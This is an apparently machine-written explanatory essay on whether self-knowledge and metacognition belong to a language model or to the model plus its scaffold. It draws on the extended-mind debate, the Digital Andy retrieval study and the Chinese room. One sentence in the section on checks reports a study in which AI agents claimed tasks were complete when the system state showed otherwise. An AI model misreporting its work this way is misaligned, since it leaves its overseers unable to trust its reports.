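# Whose self-knowledge is it? Attributing metacognition to a language model or to the model with its scaffold

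## The model, the scaffold and the question of whose self-knowledge it is

A large language model is a neural network that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to continue whatever text it receives. People rarely use one on its own. A chatbot or a coding assistant consists of a model and an ordinary computer program around it. The program writes the model's instructions, keeps notes for it, runs its code, checks its answers and determines when to call it again. Engineers call such a program a scaffold, a harness or a wrapper. A model with a good scaffold can catch mistakes that the model alone would miss, and can stop when a task is too hard for it. If a person did this, psychologists would call it metacognition, which means assessing and regulating one's own thinking. It is less obvious what the word applies to in a model with a scaffold, because one component may have produced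 the answer and another may have flagged it as possibly wrong.

### One call, and the program around it

The bare model is the trained network alone. In a single call, software splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network passes them through its layers of numerical weights to produce a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the network again until the reply is complete. The call doesn't change the weights, and nothing from it carries over to the next call. Models are stateless in this sense, as Trott notes in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*. A chatbot seems to remember the conversation only because the program pastes the earlier turns into each new prompt. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, compare the context window, the text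 a network can take in at once, to working memory. Long-term knowledge is stored in the weights, and only further training can change it.

The bare model includes the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, since no outside program intervenes while they write it. It also includes any fine-tuning, since that changes the weights themselves. The linguist Tal Linzen, whom Trott quotes, uses a narrower definition and would keep the term "LLM" for networks trained only by self-supervision.

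For everything else, van Duijn and colleagues have an equation: an agentic LLM is an LLM plus a harness. The common parts of a harness are these:

- A system prompt, the standing instructions that the program places ahead of the user's text. It may give the model a name, today's date or a list of its tools.
- A loop, which calls the model, carries out the action that the model proposed, puts the result into the next prompt and calls again. The loop also enforces limits on steps, cost and time.
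- A memory store, where the program saves notes and from which it retrieves the ones that seem relevant.
- Tools such as a search engine, a calculator or a Python interpreter. The model writes a request in a fixed format and the program executes it.
- A critic call, which is a further call, to the same model or another one, with a prompt that asks for faults in the first answer.
- Checking code: tests and validators that accept or reject an output with no model involved.

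*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) explains why developers add scaffolds to models. An unaided model loses context between sessions, works out long procedures afresh and differently each time, and handles outside services unreliably when it has only free-form text to work with. The review borrows Donald Norman's idea that external aids, which he called "cognitive artifacts", often change the task without changing the user's ability. A shopping list, for example, replaces recalling the items with the easier task of recognising them on paper, but it doesn't improve anyone's memory. In the same way, a coding agent with project notes, fixed tool formats and automatic validation faces a different problem from a model that must hold a whole repository in one prompt. The model may be identical in both cases, so a better result is not evidence that the model itself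 has improved.

### Monitoring and control

The usual scheme for metacognition comes from Nelson and Narens (1990), who split cognitive processes into two levels. The object level carries out the task, such as recalling a word. The meta level contains a model of the object level, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* describes as a sort of running simulation. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, and control is the flow of commands back down. A student who judges that she will have forgotten the Finnish for "spoon" by tomorrow is monitoring, and if she therefore reviews the word, she is exercising control. She may also judge correctly but not review it. Van Duijn and colleagues see the same gap between monitoring and control in language models, which may carry information about the quality of an answer but fail to act on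 it.

Nothing in the two-level diagram says that both levels must sit in one head or one network, and a scaffold can supply either flow.

| Who monitors | Who controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Model | Within one reply, the model spots a slip in its written reasoning and redoes the step |
| Model | Scaffold | The model states 40% confidence, and the program has a rule that starts a web search below 70% |
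| Scaffold | Model | The program runs tests and puts the failures into the next prompt, and the model chooses what to change |
| Scaffold | Scaffold | The program detects the same failed command three times in a row and ends the run |

*Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), describes a more elaborate arrangement that Sun and colleagues built for agents that search the web at length. A fast monitor compares the agent's reasoning with the evidence it has retrieved. When the two diverge, a slower monitor consults records of past experience and issues a correction. Sun and colleagues deliberately kept this supervision separate from the agent's reasoning.

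Such checks may not count as metacognition. Van Duijn and colleagues point out in their chapter on cognition that verification modules monitor outputs, not internal states. A unit test encodes what correct code should do, but it contains no model of the network that wrote the code, and Nelson and Narens place such a model at the meta level. On a strict reading, then, the test is closer to external inspection than to metacognition. That reading may be too strict, since human monitoring is also indirect. People rely on how easily an answer came to mind, a cue that misleads them when they reason in a hurry.

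Researchers also distinguish internal from external implementations of metacognition, but they draw the line in different places. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024) call an implementation external when users or surrounding systems monitor and regulate the output, and internal when the mechanism is in the model's architecture or its "inference procedures". They count Tree of Thoughts as internal, a method in which lines of reasoning branch, compete and backtrack. In its original form, a search program runs the method by calling the model many times, so by the single-call standard the program is a scaffold. "Internal" in this usage means that the user no longer has to do the work, though a program outside the network may still do some of it.

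*Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (2025), a position paper, classifies metacognition as extrinsic if human experts fixed the mechanism in advance and intrinsic if the agent directs it. By that test, a check that an agent devised for itself and saved as code could plausibly count as intrinsic even though it is entirely outside the weights. The paper objects to extrinsic mechanisms because they don't adapt. A fixed self-improvement loop loses its effect when the agent meets new kinds of task, or when it gets better at solving problems faster than it gets better at evaluating its solutions.

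Some cases don't fit neatly on either side of a line between the model and its scaffold. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, improved decisions about when to use a tool. The useful information was inside the network, but the probe that read it was external, so Liu and colleagues class the result as an external intervention rather than the model's own judgement.

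### Self-knowledge as a measured ability

Self-knowledge here means accurate, usable information that a system has about its own abilities, states, acts and limits. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) makes this testable by asking whether a system's descriptions of itself are accurate, stable across prompts, calibrated, and predictive of what the system then does. It leaves aside whether those descriptions come from genuine introspection. The question of consciousness can also be set aside. Liu and colleagues cite work holding that metacognition can operate in people without their awareness, and they see no reason it couldn't operate functionally in a language model.

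Researchers measure two easily confused properties of confidence. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right. Sensitivity is how much higher confidence is on right answers than on wrong ones. A model that reports 70% confidence on every question and gets 70% of them right has perfect calibration but no sensitivity, so a scaffold couldn't use its confidence to decide which answers to flag.

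The taxonomy in *AwarenessBench* (2026) distinguishes situational awareness from the related abilities of metacognition and self-awareness by its target. Metacognition is directed at cognition, self-awareness at the model itself, and situational awareness at the environment, excluding the people and other models in it. Writers on AI safety mostly use "situational awareness" more broadly, to mean a model's knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances it is running in, and the ability to use that knowledge, for which a standard example is telling a test from real use.

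For a model in a scaffold, the "self" in all these definitions changes with the scaffold. One item on the list in *Machine Psychometrics* is whether a system can distinguish its real capabilities from tools it does not have. But the correct answer to "can you search the web?" is no for the bare model and yes for the same weights inside a program with a search tool.

### A flagged answer and three questions about it

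Suppose a user asks for a Python function that counts the working days between two dates. The model writes one and, when the user asks how sure it is, answers 100%. But the function miscounts whenever the period starts on a Sunday. The program around the model runs a dozen stored tests, one of them fails, and the user receives the function with a warning that it is unreliable. Such confident errors are plausible, since Liu and colleagues cite findings of high-certainty hallucination (false statements made with great confidence) across models and tasks. To the user, it looks as if something in the system knew that the answer was wrong.

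An experiment can settle what caused the good outcome. The warning disappears when the tests are switched off, so the tests made the difference. But contributing to the outcome isn't enough to show knowledge, because the warning also disappears when the server is unplugged, and nobody attributes knowledge about Sundays to the power supply.

Switching components off cannot show which of them belong to the subject that knows, because that requires a criterion for what counts as part of a knower. The extended-mind thesis, which holds that things outside the head can literally be part of a person's mind, offers a broad criterion. Trott raises the familiar worry of "cognitive bloat": if a search engine belongs to the system, it is hard to see why every page it has indexed should not. He suggests asking which components took part in a particular operation and treating those as one cognitive system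 for that operation, without implying that the system is conscious. Zhou and colleagues are more cautious. They locate agency in the coupling of model and harness, as a design principle, and decline to commit to stronger claims about what a mind is made of.

Which score to report depends on what the reader will do with it. Trott uses arithmetic as an example. Someone building a maths tutor needs to know whether the reliable answers came from a model alone or from a model with a calculator, and will be let down if she deploys the model alone because of results obtained with the calculator. A researcher who wants to know whether language alone can teach a network to track other people's beliefs needs the bare model's result, because an added memory module would spoil the test. In the working-days example, the user cares how often a bad function reaches her without a warning, which is a fact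 about the system. A developer who plans to move the model into a program without those tests should look at the bare model's confidence, which was completely wrong on this item.

We can answer the reporting question even if we never answer the one about the knower. Confusion arises when people treat a result that bears on one of the three questions as an answer to another. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) adds a monitoring layer to an agent to predict failures and hand the task to a human, and calls the layer "self-aware". A lower failure rate would show that the layer is useful, but not that anything in the system is aware of itself.

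Scholten and colleagues run the opposite risk. They use "LLM" mainly for deployed products such as ChatGPT, including their safety mechanisms and memory components, and then argue that LLMs lack monitoring and control. Their argument is about how a network generates text from skewed samples of information, so it applies less well to a product that also verifies its output. They set such verification aside as a fallible technical fix that lacks a theory of where biases come from, but fallible verification is still a form of monitoring.

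### The model, the system, or no one

The claim that the model knew the function was wrong is hard to defend, because the model said it was certain the function was right. If the program sends the failed test back and the model replies that it made a mistake, the model has learned of its error the way any reader of the test log would.

In other cases there is more evidence that the self-knowledge belongs to the model itself. Van Duijn and colleagues recount that Kadavath and colleagues found models well calibrated on multiple-choice questions as early as 2022. Binder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. It did this better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour, which suggests privileged access, a way of knowing about oneself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. But Song and colleagues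 (2025) found no such advantage when models judged whether sentences were grammatical. The textbook concludes that the access is limited at best, which seems right given these results.

Anyone impressed by the warning would naturally answer "the system." Van Duijn and colleagues allow that a capacity missing from a bare model may appear when the model is put in a harness, and they extend this to metacognition. Their example is the cooperative card game Hanabi, where models failed to coordinate without explicit reasoning and verification steps but played reasonably with them.

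Some also argue that the self-knowledge belongs to no one. Liu and colleagues report the view that a network which generates text token by token has no real cognition to monitor, and that its apparent self-assessment is a by-product of copying patterns in human writing. Someone who holds this view is unlikely to attribute knowledge to a dozen stored tests either. But accepting the view doesn't change how often the warnings are right.

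Van Duijn and colleagues warn that some studies of cognition take the bare model as their unit of analysis, while others take the whole system. Liu and colleagues find no consensus even on what "metacognition" means for language models. One group they cite defines it as evaluating competence from internal representations, which only the network could do. Others use the word for any reflection on an output followed by a revision, which a scaffold can arrange with two calls to the model. Van Duijn and colleagues count a growing body of behavioural tests of self-knowledge in bare models and a few studies of the network's internals. For agents working inside a scaffold, they list a handful of behavioural studies and none on internals, so the claim that the system knows itself currently rests on less evidence.

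## Otto's notebook: when an outside aid is part of a mind

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) named the extended-mind thesis and gave its criterion, that an outside object belongs to a knower if it does the right job. Their example of a man with a notebook is still the usual starting point for the debate.

### What Otto has in common with Inga

Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which the player fits falling shapes into slots. A player can imagine a shape turning, or press a button that turns it on the screen. Kirsh and Maglio had calculated that a quarter turn takes about 300 milliseconds with the button, including the time to select the button, and about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination. They also had evidence that players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it fits, and not only to put it in place. Clark and Chalmers then imagine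 a future player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of her thinking. The button does the same work, and the only obvious difference is that it is outside her head. Clark and Chalmers argue that nobody can appeal to the skull as the mind's boundary when that boundary is in dispute.

The general rule, which philosophers call the parity principle, is that a process outside the head is cognitive if we would readily accept it as cognitive were it inside.

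The argument so far concerns processing. Someone could accept it and still hold that beliefs are all in the brain, so Clark and Chalmers add a second example. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. She believed the museum was there before she recalled it, since most of a person's beliefs are in storage at any given moment. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns and looks it up when he needs it. He hears about the same exhibition, finds the address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street.

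We explain Inga's walk by her wish to see the exhibition and her belief about the address. We could explain Otto's walk by his belief that the museum is at whatever address is in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers call this "one step too many", because nobody explains Inga's behaviour by her beliefs about her memory, and the notebook is as constant in Otto's life as memory is in hers. They also imagine a Twin Otto, identical from the skin inwards, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake and so walks there. If beliefs explain such behaviour, the two men have different beliefs although their brains are the same.

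Four features of the case make the notebook a good candidate:

- Otto rarely acts on a matter that the notebook covers without consulting it.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically endorses what he reads there.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and that is why it is in the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether a person must have consciously endorsed information in the past for it to count as a belief, because people may acquire beliefs without ever consciously accepting them, for instance through subliminal perception. Schwengerer, in *Extending Introspection*, sees a problem either way. Without this condition, it is hard to distinguish remembering from learning afresh, but with it, an extended belief depends on a conscious act inside the head.

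The differences between Otto and Inga seem shallow to Clark and Chalmers. A thief could take the notebook, but a surgeon could damage Inga's memory, and she can't use it when she is asleep. Otto's access is slower, but a person with a poor connection to her own biological memory would still have beliefs. Otto also has to look at the page, whereas Inga just remembers. They reply that reading counts as perceiving something external only if the notebook is outside Otto's mind, which they deny.

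Clark and Chalmers argue that we ought to use the word "belief" in a way that covers Otto's case, because the wider concept explains more. They don't claim that ordinary speakers would attribute the belief to him, so appeals to usage don't refute them. But their case for Otto's belief is therefore only as good as the explanations the wider concept provides.

### Connected to a mind, or part of one

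Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa think the argument goes wrong at the start, because a close connection to a thinking process doesn't make something part of that process. To illustrate this coupling-constitution objection, they ask in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and answer on Clark's behalf that it was "coupled to the mathematician". In *The bounds of cognition* (2001), they accept that extended thinking is possible but argue that nobody has shown that it happens.

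Zed Adams and Maher defend the thesis in *Cognitive Spread*. In their view, the claim is that Otto and the notebook together make up a third thing, in which the notebook does what memory does in Inga. They point out that nobody infers from the connection that the notebook is part of Otto's body. They also think the pencil is a bad example, because it contributed nothing to the calculation. The mathematician worked out 2 + 2 in her head and then wrote down the result. But when someone multiplies two eight-digit numbers on paper, the positions of the written digits are part of how she gets the answer.

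Rowlands (2009), in an essay also called *The Extended Mind*, similarly replies that people who want to reclassify an outside process as cognitive haven't mistaken a mere cause of cognition for a part of it. But he accepts that they need a criterion for what counts as cognitive to justify the reclassification, and he traces the other main objections to the lack of one. It therefore seems that Adams and Aizawa have not found a simple fallacy, but that the connection between Otto and his notebook doesn't establish much by itself.

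Robert Rupert describes the same facts more modestly. He holds that thinking is embedded in its surroundings, meaning that it happens inside the organism but depends on outside structures and may work badly without them. On this view, Otto would be lost without his notebook, but the notebook still wouldn't be part of his mind. Rowlands describes the difference as one between depending on outside structures and being partly composed of them.

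Rupert appeals to the generation effect, the finding that people remember pairs of items better when they make up their own connections between them. He argues that some notebook systems would not show this effect, such as one where the subject invents the connecting sentences but an experimenter writes them in the notebook. Other notebook systems might show it, but only because of how they happened to be set up. He concludes that notebooks and biological memories are too different to belong to one psychological kind.

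Rowlands answers that we should expect a notebook to differ from biological memory. People write things down because ink is stable in a way that memory isn't, and an aid that duplicated the brain would be of little use. But he admits that this gives no reason to call the ink cognitive. The disagreement comes from functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role. The notebook qualifies as memory if we describe memory's role coarsely, as storing information and supplying it when needed, but not if the description includes details such as the generation effect. Rowlands thinks each side assumes the description it needs, and he sees a danger of stalemate. Further observation of Otto wouldn't help, because both sides agree about what he does and what causes it. A psychologist who studies how people forget has good reason to prefer Rupert's classification, while someone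 who only wants to predict which street Otto will walk to can ignore the dispute.

The worry about cognitive bloat arises here too. Otto might use a telephone directory every day and trust it completely. Clark and Chalmers can exclude it only by requiring past endorsement, the condition they doubt. They expect the Internet to fail on several counts for most people, but they allow that a waiter at a favourite restaurant might hold some of a regular customer's beliefs about meals. Rowlands would exclude the directory because nobody owns its entries in the relevant sense. He counts a process as cognitive if it transforms information-bearing structures, has the function of making information newly available, does so by producing a representation in a subject, and belongs to that subject. He presents this only as a sufficient condition, so a process that fails it could still be cognitive. To exclude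 the directory, he needs his separate claim that every cognitive process must have an owner, and he leaves the explanation of ownership to other work.

Zed Adams and Maher look for the limit in responsibility. They describe Nat, who jumps off a platform on a bungee cord. Nat's body and the cord affect each other at every moment, yet none of his thinking is in the cord. For thought to spread across a system, they argue, the system as a whole must take responsibility for its representations, which it does by criticising them at three levels:

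- It corrects particular items. Otto finds no museum at 11 East 53rd Street, telephones to ask, and changes "East" to "West".
- It revises its rules. Otto discovers that the notes he makes when drunk mislead him, and tries different policies until one works.
- It can give up its whole way of doing things. Otto develops a tremor, can no longer read his own writing, and abandons the notebook.

A bungee cord represents nothing, so Nat and his cord have nothing to correct. An obvious objection is that Otto, not the notebook, does all the criticising. Zed Adams and Maher reply that Inga's memories don't check themselves either, yet they are part of her mind. This shows that a responsible system can have passive parts, but not that the notebook is one of them. An accountant corrects entries in a ledger, changes her bookkeeping rules and may eventually give up paper, which is equally consistent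 with the ledger being a tool she looks after. Self-criticism may well be necessary for being a knower, but it doesn't settle which things are part of the knower.

### From an extended process to an extended Otto

At the end of their paper, Clark and Chalmers also conclude that Otto himself extends into the notebook. They argue that a person's stored beliefs are part of who she is, because a self limited to what is currently in mind would be only a series of passing states. If we include stored beliefs, they think we must include those in the notebook.

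Unlike them, Rowlands thinks the standard arguments apply to mental processes and perhaps to mental states, but not to the subject who has them, at least not without a lot more argument. The movement of a saw is part of sawing without making the saw part of the carpenter. His view of the process is also narrower than theirs. He counts Otto's opening the notebook and turning to the right page as part of remembering, because these actions make the address available to him, but he doesn't count the sentence on the page as a belief.

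Baker (2009), in *Persons and the Extended-Mind Thesis*, also rejects selves made of relatively short-lived couplings between an organism and its equipment. She holds that the subjects of experience are enduring beings with integrated bodies. But she allows nonbiological parts in subpersonal states, which are states of the machinery that enables a person to think, not of the person as a whole. So she could accept much external machinery without accepting an extended person.

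These views differ over who knows the address. If Otto himself extends into the notebook, the notebook is part of the knower, whereas if only his remembering extends, the notebook is one of the means by which Otto knows. John Haugeland, an early proponent of extended cognition, argued that the road from Berkeley to San Jose is part of the cognitive system that finds the way there. According to Zed Adams and Maher, he seems to have thought it a mistake to ask whose mind the road belongs to. That position is consistent, but it makes self-knowledge hard to discuss, because self-knowledge requires someone who both has the knowledge and is its subject.

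### A notebook about Otto himself

Otto's notebook could contain entries about Otto as well as about museums. *Extended Self-Knowledge* (Carter and Pritchard 2018) describes a version of Otto who records his own beliefs, feelings and desires because he would otherwise forget them. When he wants to know about his mental life, he consults the notebook.

Otto's way of finding out what he believes doesn't look much like ordinary self-knowledge. People usually know their own minds directly, but Otto has to consult his notebook first. We usually take a person's word for what she believes, but if a lot depended on Otto's answer, we would want to check the notebook. Introspection is also supposed to work only on one's own mind, whereas Inga could read the notebook as well as Otto can.

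Carter and Pritchard think the first two differences disappear once we take the comparison with memory seriously. If Otto uses the notebook as automatically and uncritically as Inga uses her memory, his knowledge is as direct as hers and his word should carry the same authority. They concede that his method isn't private, but they deny that introspection has to be. The usual conditions for introspection are that it concerns mental states, and that these are one's own and part of one's current mental life.

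That last condition is a bigger problem than they acknowledge. An entry about Otto's bad mood last Tuesday describes a past state, and he may be cheerful when he reads it. He might be finding out what he now believes about Tuesday, but not how he feels now.

Schwengerer considers an Otto who is asked whether he believes that the museum is on 53rd Street, looks in his notebook, and says that he does. In effect, Otto follows the rule that if he reads something in his notebook, he should believe that he believes it. If he automatically endorses what he reads, the rule can't go wrong, because reading the entry makes him believe it and so makes his report true. An observer looking over his shoulder can follow a parallel rule and will also be right about Otto's stored beliefs. But the observer can't tell from the page whether Otto has the belief in mind at that moment, while Otto, who is reading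 it, can. Schwengerer concludes that Otto has a distinct kind of self-knowledge, which differs from both ordinary introspection and the way we learn about other people's minds. Brie Gertler takes the similarity between Otto and the observer as a reason to deny that the notebook contains beliefs at all.

The guarantee doesn't extend to errors and moods. If Otto reads "I often mix up dates" and endorses it, he is right that he believes it, but he could still be wrong that he mixes them up. That depends on how often he has done so and whether he kept track accurately. The same goes for "I was miserable all week." The notebook gives him nearly infallible knowledge of what he believes about himself, but only ordinary, fallible evidence about whether those beliefs are correct.

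A doctor who read the same pages would have the same evidence as Otto, and she might even draw better conclusions from it, because she has seen other patients. Otto has the notebook with him more often, but Schwengerer regards this advantage as accidental, since anyone who followed Otto around could share it. So Otto knows about his own errors but has no privileged access to them. Inga may not be much better off. If she knows that she mixes up dates, she probably knows it because she remembers missed appointments, and her friends remember them too.

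Carter and Pritchard claim that the notebook has the advantage of stability. Biological memory favours both whatever stood out at the time and personal beliefs from adolescence and early adulthood. Written entries don't fade selectively. But Otto still decides what to write down, and he is more likely to record a striking mistake than a dull one, so the notebook may share some of this bias.

### An aid whose job is to raise doubt

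Wheeler, in *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind*, describes a prominent view that to know something, a person must earn credit for her true belief by applying her own cognitive abilities correctly. Pritchard illustrates the idea with Temp, who reads the temperature from a broken thermometer while a hidden helper adjusts the room to match it. Temp is always right, but not through any ability of his own, so Pritchard denies that he knows the temperature. Pritchard thinks Otto has a better claim to knowledge, because he realised that his memory was failing and deliberately adopted the notebook to make up for it.

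Clark (2015), in *What "Extended Me" Knows*, objects that the original case deliberately left out any examination of the notebook, because people don't normally inspect their memory before relying on it. The more carefully Otto examines the notebook, the more it resembles equipment rather than memory. But if he never examines it, it is hard to see how it gives him knowledge on Pritchard's account. So it seems that the notebook can't both be part of Otto's mind and give him knowledge.

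Clark tries to resolve the dilemma by making the checking unconscious. He favours a theory on which the brain constantly estimates how reliable its sources of information are and weights them accordingly, so that vision counts for less in fog. He imagines a second Temp, whose helper takes Wednesdays off. This Temp's brain gradually learns to disregard the thermometer on Wednesdays, without his ever noticing. Otto's brain can treat the notebook in the same way, trusting it as long as it proves reliable. If brains do work like this, the dilemma would be removed. The monitoring would also take place in Otto's head, with the notebook as one of the sources monitored.

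Otto could use the notebook for some of this work by marking every entry he made while drunk and writing on the first page that marked entries are often wrong. Suppose he later finds a marked entry about dinner on Friday. He accepts the warning as automatically as he accepts the museum's address, so the warning meets all four conditions. The dinner entry no longer meets them all, because he now hesitates over it. Inga, too, may stop believing something when she remembers that she heard it from a liar.

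Automatic endorsement therefore works for an aid that raises doubts, as long as the doubts are about something other than the aid itself. It fails for a note to distrust everything in the notebook, because endorsing that note gives Otto a reason not to endorse it.

A more practical difficulty is that Otto may check the notebook after he reads the warning, by studying the handwriting or ringing the friend he was supposed to meet. While he does so, he is questioning the notebook instead of simply trusting it. Clark thinks this counts only temporarily against the notebook's being part of Otto, which is plausible for an address book that its owner seldom questions. But a page of warnings that works will make Otto check other pages nearly every time he uses it.

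Some outside aids help people stay vigilant without working through belief. Clark borrows an example from Krist Vaesen about Sissi, who operates an airport baggage scanner. The work is dull and her attention drifts, so the scanner occasionally shows a false image of a suspicious object to keep her alert. It would defeat the purpose if Sissi came to believe that every such object was real. The images improve her attention, much as the Tetris button speeds up a rotation, so the parity principle might apply to them even though the conditions for belief don't. Clark leaves open whether the scanner is part of her mind.

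Smart, Andrada and Clowes (2022), in *Phenomenal transparency and the extended mind*, reject the idea that an aid must go unnoticed in use to count as part of a mind. If they are right, Otto's awareness of his notebook doesn't rule it out as part of his mind. But he can be aware of the notebook and still believe each entry as soon as he reads it, so their argument doesn't cover the entries he doubts. To include those, a defender of the extended mind would also have to relax the requirement that Otto endorse entries automatically. The defender would then find it hard to explain why Otto's mind includes a notebook he checks carefully but not a newspaper he reads with the same care.

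## Digital Andy: when the program calls the model

Otto decides for himself when to open his notebook. Many programs built around language models look things up before the model receives the question, so the argument about Otto may not apply to them. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) examined the comparison in *ChatGPT, extended*, using a system they had built to answer questions about the work of co-author Andy Clark, who also co-wrote the original argument about Otto.

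### A million words of Andy Clark

They collected 58 publications with Clark as first author, seven of them books, and removed footnotes, figures and reference lists, which left about 980,000 words. They divided the text in two ways, at paragraph breaks (7,931 pieces) and at section headings (1,086 pieces). An OpenAI model then converted each piece into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An online database holds the pieces and their embeddings.

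When a user enters a question, a desktop program called the Digital Andy App obtains an embedding of the question and retrieves the pieces closest to it, either 20 paragraphs or five sections. It pastes them into a prompt with the question and an instruction to use the retrieved information. It then adds a system prompt that encourages the model to impersonate Clark, sends everything to GPT-3.5 Turbo and displays the reply. This technique, retrieval-augmented generation, leaves the model's weights unchanged. Schwitzgebel and colleagues had earlier used fine-tuning, which does change the weights, to train GPT-3 on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

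In December 2023, Smart, Clowes and Clark put 20 questions to the model under four conditions. Two used retrieval, one with paragraphs and one with sections. The other two had no retrieval and differed only in the system prompt, which was either the ordinary "You are a helpful assistant" or the one about impersonating Clark.

With the ordinary prompt and no retrieval, the model answered "Who is Otto?" with a remark about the name's Germanic origins, and said it was not familiar with "wideware", a term from Clark's work. With retrieval, it got both right. To the authors' surprise, it also got both right with the Clark system prompt alone, and some of its other answers were nearly as good as with retrieval. The model had presumably seen Clark's work in training, and the ordinary prompt hadn't brought that knowledge out. So the model was wrong about itself when it said it didn't know the word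 "wideware".

Retrieval still helped. Without it, even the Clark prompt produced an answer about the Dark Room Problem that left out its connection with predictive processing, the theory that brains constantly predict their own sensory input. Only retrieval by paragraph found Clark's cat, Lolo. The search by section missed it because a passing mention hardly affects the embedding of a long section. These comparisons rest on one reply per question and the authors' informal judgement of quality. They show that the weights contained some of Clark's philosophy, but not how much retrieval improved the answers.

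### When the model already has the answer

Otto needs his notebook because he can't remember the address. If GPT-3.5 already has much of Clark's philosophy in its weights, its database looks less like Otto's notebook. Smart and colleagues call this the redundancy problem.

They answer by imagining that Inga, whose memory is fine, looks up the museum in a notebook anyway. If she goes to 53rd Street because of the entry, as Otto does because of his, it hardly seems to matter that she could have remembered the address. Similarly, someone who can multiply 777 by 999 in her head may still do it on paper, and she then uses the paper just as someone who needed it would. But if Inga read the entry, disregarded it and went by memory, the notebook would have contributed nothing.

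The question is whether GPT-3.5 used the retrieved text. Some replies mentioned the "retrieved information" even though the prompt told the model not to, and the replies differed from those it gave with the Clark prompt alone. The clearest evidence is probably Lolo the cat, which the model mentioned only when the right paragraph was in the prompt. The paper also points out that the overlap comes from the choice of philosopher. A database of unpublished papers wouldn't have the problem. This answer seems right, but it has to be checked case by case, because a model may use retrieved text for one question and ignore it for the next.

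### Who calls whom

Otto opens his notebook because he wants to go to the museum. The agency problem is that GPT-3.5 does nothing to start a search. The app receives the question, searches the database, calls the model and collects the reply. If the app and the model form one extended process, Smart and colleagues see no reason to treat the app as an extension of the model rather than the model as an extension of the app.

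The agency problem depends on what "Digital Andy" means. The paper first uses the name for the model together with the retrieved text, but in this argument it means the model alone. Under the first definition, the retrieved text is already part of Digital Andy, so its inclusion needs no argument. The agency problem threatens the more interesting claim that the model extends into the database.

They conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended system, though they admit that the matter isn't clear-cut. In a footnote they add that they disagree among themselves about how much the agency problem matters, and that the text gives the view of the lead author, Paul Smart.

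One good objection is that memories often come to Inga without her looking for them. When she smells floor polish and remembers her school, the memory is still hers even though she didn't ask for it. By the parity principle, we shouldn't exclude an outside store merely because it delivers information unasked. But Inga's memory depends on what is going on in her at the time, whereas the app's search depends only on the user's question and would return the same paragraphs for any model.

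In a case that supports the same view, a helper called George looks things up for Otto. Smart and colleagues think Otto might still count as extended if George responds to his requests or watches him closely enough to anticipate what he needs. So who starts the search seems to matter less than whether the search responds to the state of the person or system it serves.

They also complain that the retrieved text affects the model only through the app. This is a weaker point, because everything from outside reaches a model through some program, including the results of searches the model requested.

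Both problems largely disappear in active retrieval, for which they cite a method that Jiang and colleagues published in 2023. The model attempts an answer, and the probabilities it assigned to its own words indicate how good the answer is likely to be. If they are low, a search follows and the model tries again with the results. The search happens only when the weights are likely to fall short, so it isn't redundant, and the model's own state triggers it. A program may still compare the probabilities with a threshold and run the search, so saying that the model decides may be too generous. But the search now depends on the model as George's help depends on Otto.

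By 2025 ChatGPT could also search the web without an explicit instruction, so for retrieval the agency problem may apply mainly to older designs. But solving that problem doesn't prove that the model extends into what it searches. Robert Rupert, who thinks minds depend on outside aids without including them, could still call the database a tool.

### Checks on request and checks unasked

The same reasoning applies to monitoring. In the cases that Smart and colleagues take as their standard, an individual triggers a process that then affects that individual. The tests of the working-days function meet neither condition, because the program ran them without any request from the model and sent the warning to the user instead of the model. It is at least as natural to say that the program uses a language model to write functions and then inspects them.

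Suppose instead that the model finishes the function with low confidence in how it handles weekends, then has the program run it on a period that starts on a Sunday. The program returns a wrong count, and the model corrects the function. This case is much closer to Otto's because, although an interpreter outside the model did the calculation, the model's low confidence led to the test and the result changed what the model did next.

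A request for a check doesn't by itself show that the model doubted its work. If the system prompt includes an instruction to test every function, the developer has made the decision to test, and the model will request tests whether or not it has any information about its own reliability. Letting the model choose when to request checks would give better evidence. If it requests them more often when its first draft is wrong than when it is right, it has some usable information about its own errors.

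Models can fail to check when they should. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. Van Duijn's group observes that people make many such checks out of habit, while developers have to build them into agents as verification steps. They describe this as "moving cognition" from the model to the system, and consider it an advantage because people can inspect what is outside the model.

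The model in the working-days example was 100% confident, so a program that ran tests only when the model requested them would have accepted the faulty function. Checks that the program runs without a request are most useful when the model fails to detect its own error, which is also when the model deserves the least credit for the warning.

### Crediting the whole

Someone might reply that the knower is the app and the model together, so it doesn't matter which extends the other. Philosophers have argued about a similar answer since 1980, when John Searle published his Chinese room thought experiment. Searle imagined a man who can't read Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book that tells him which Chinese characters to write in response to others. People outside pass in written questions, and he follows the rules to send back fluent answers. Searle concluded that following rules for symbols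 isn't enough for understanding.

According to the systems reply, the person is only one component, and the whole system of person, rule book and paper understands Chinese. Searle responded that the person could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. The system would then contain nothing outside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that the memorised rules produce a second subject in the same head, who does understand Chinese. Searle thought this assumed what it was supposed to prove.

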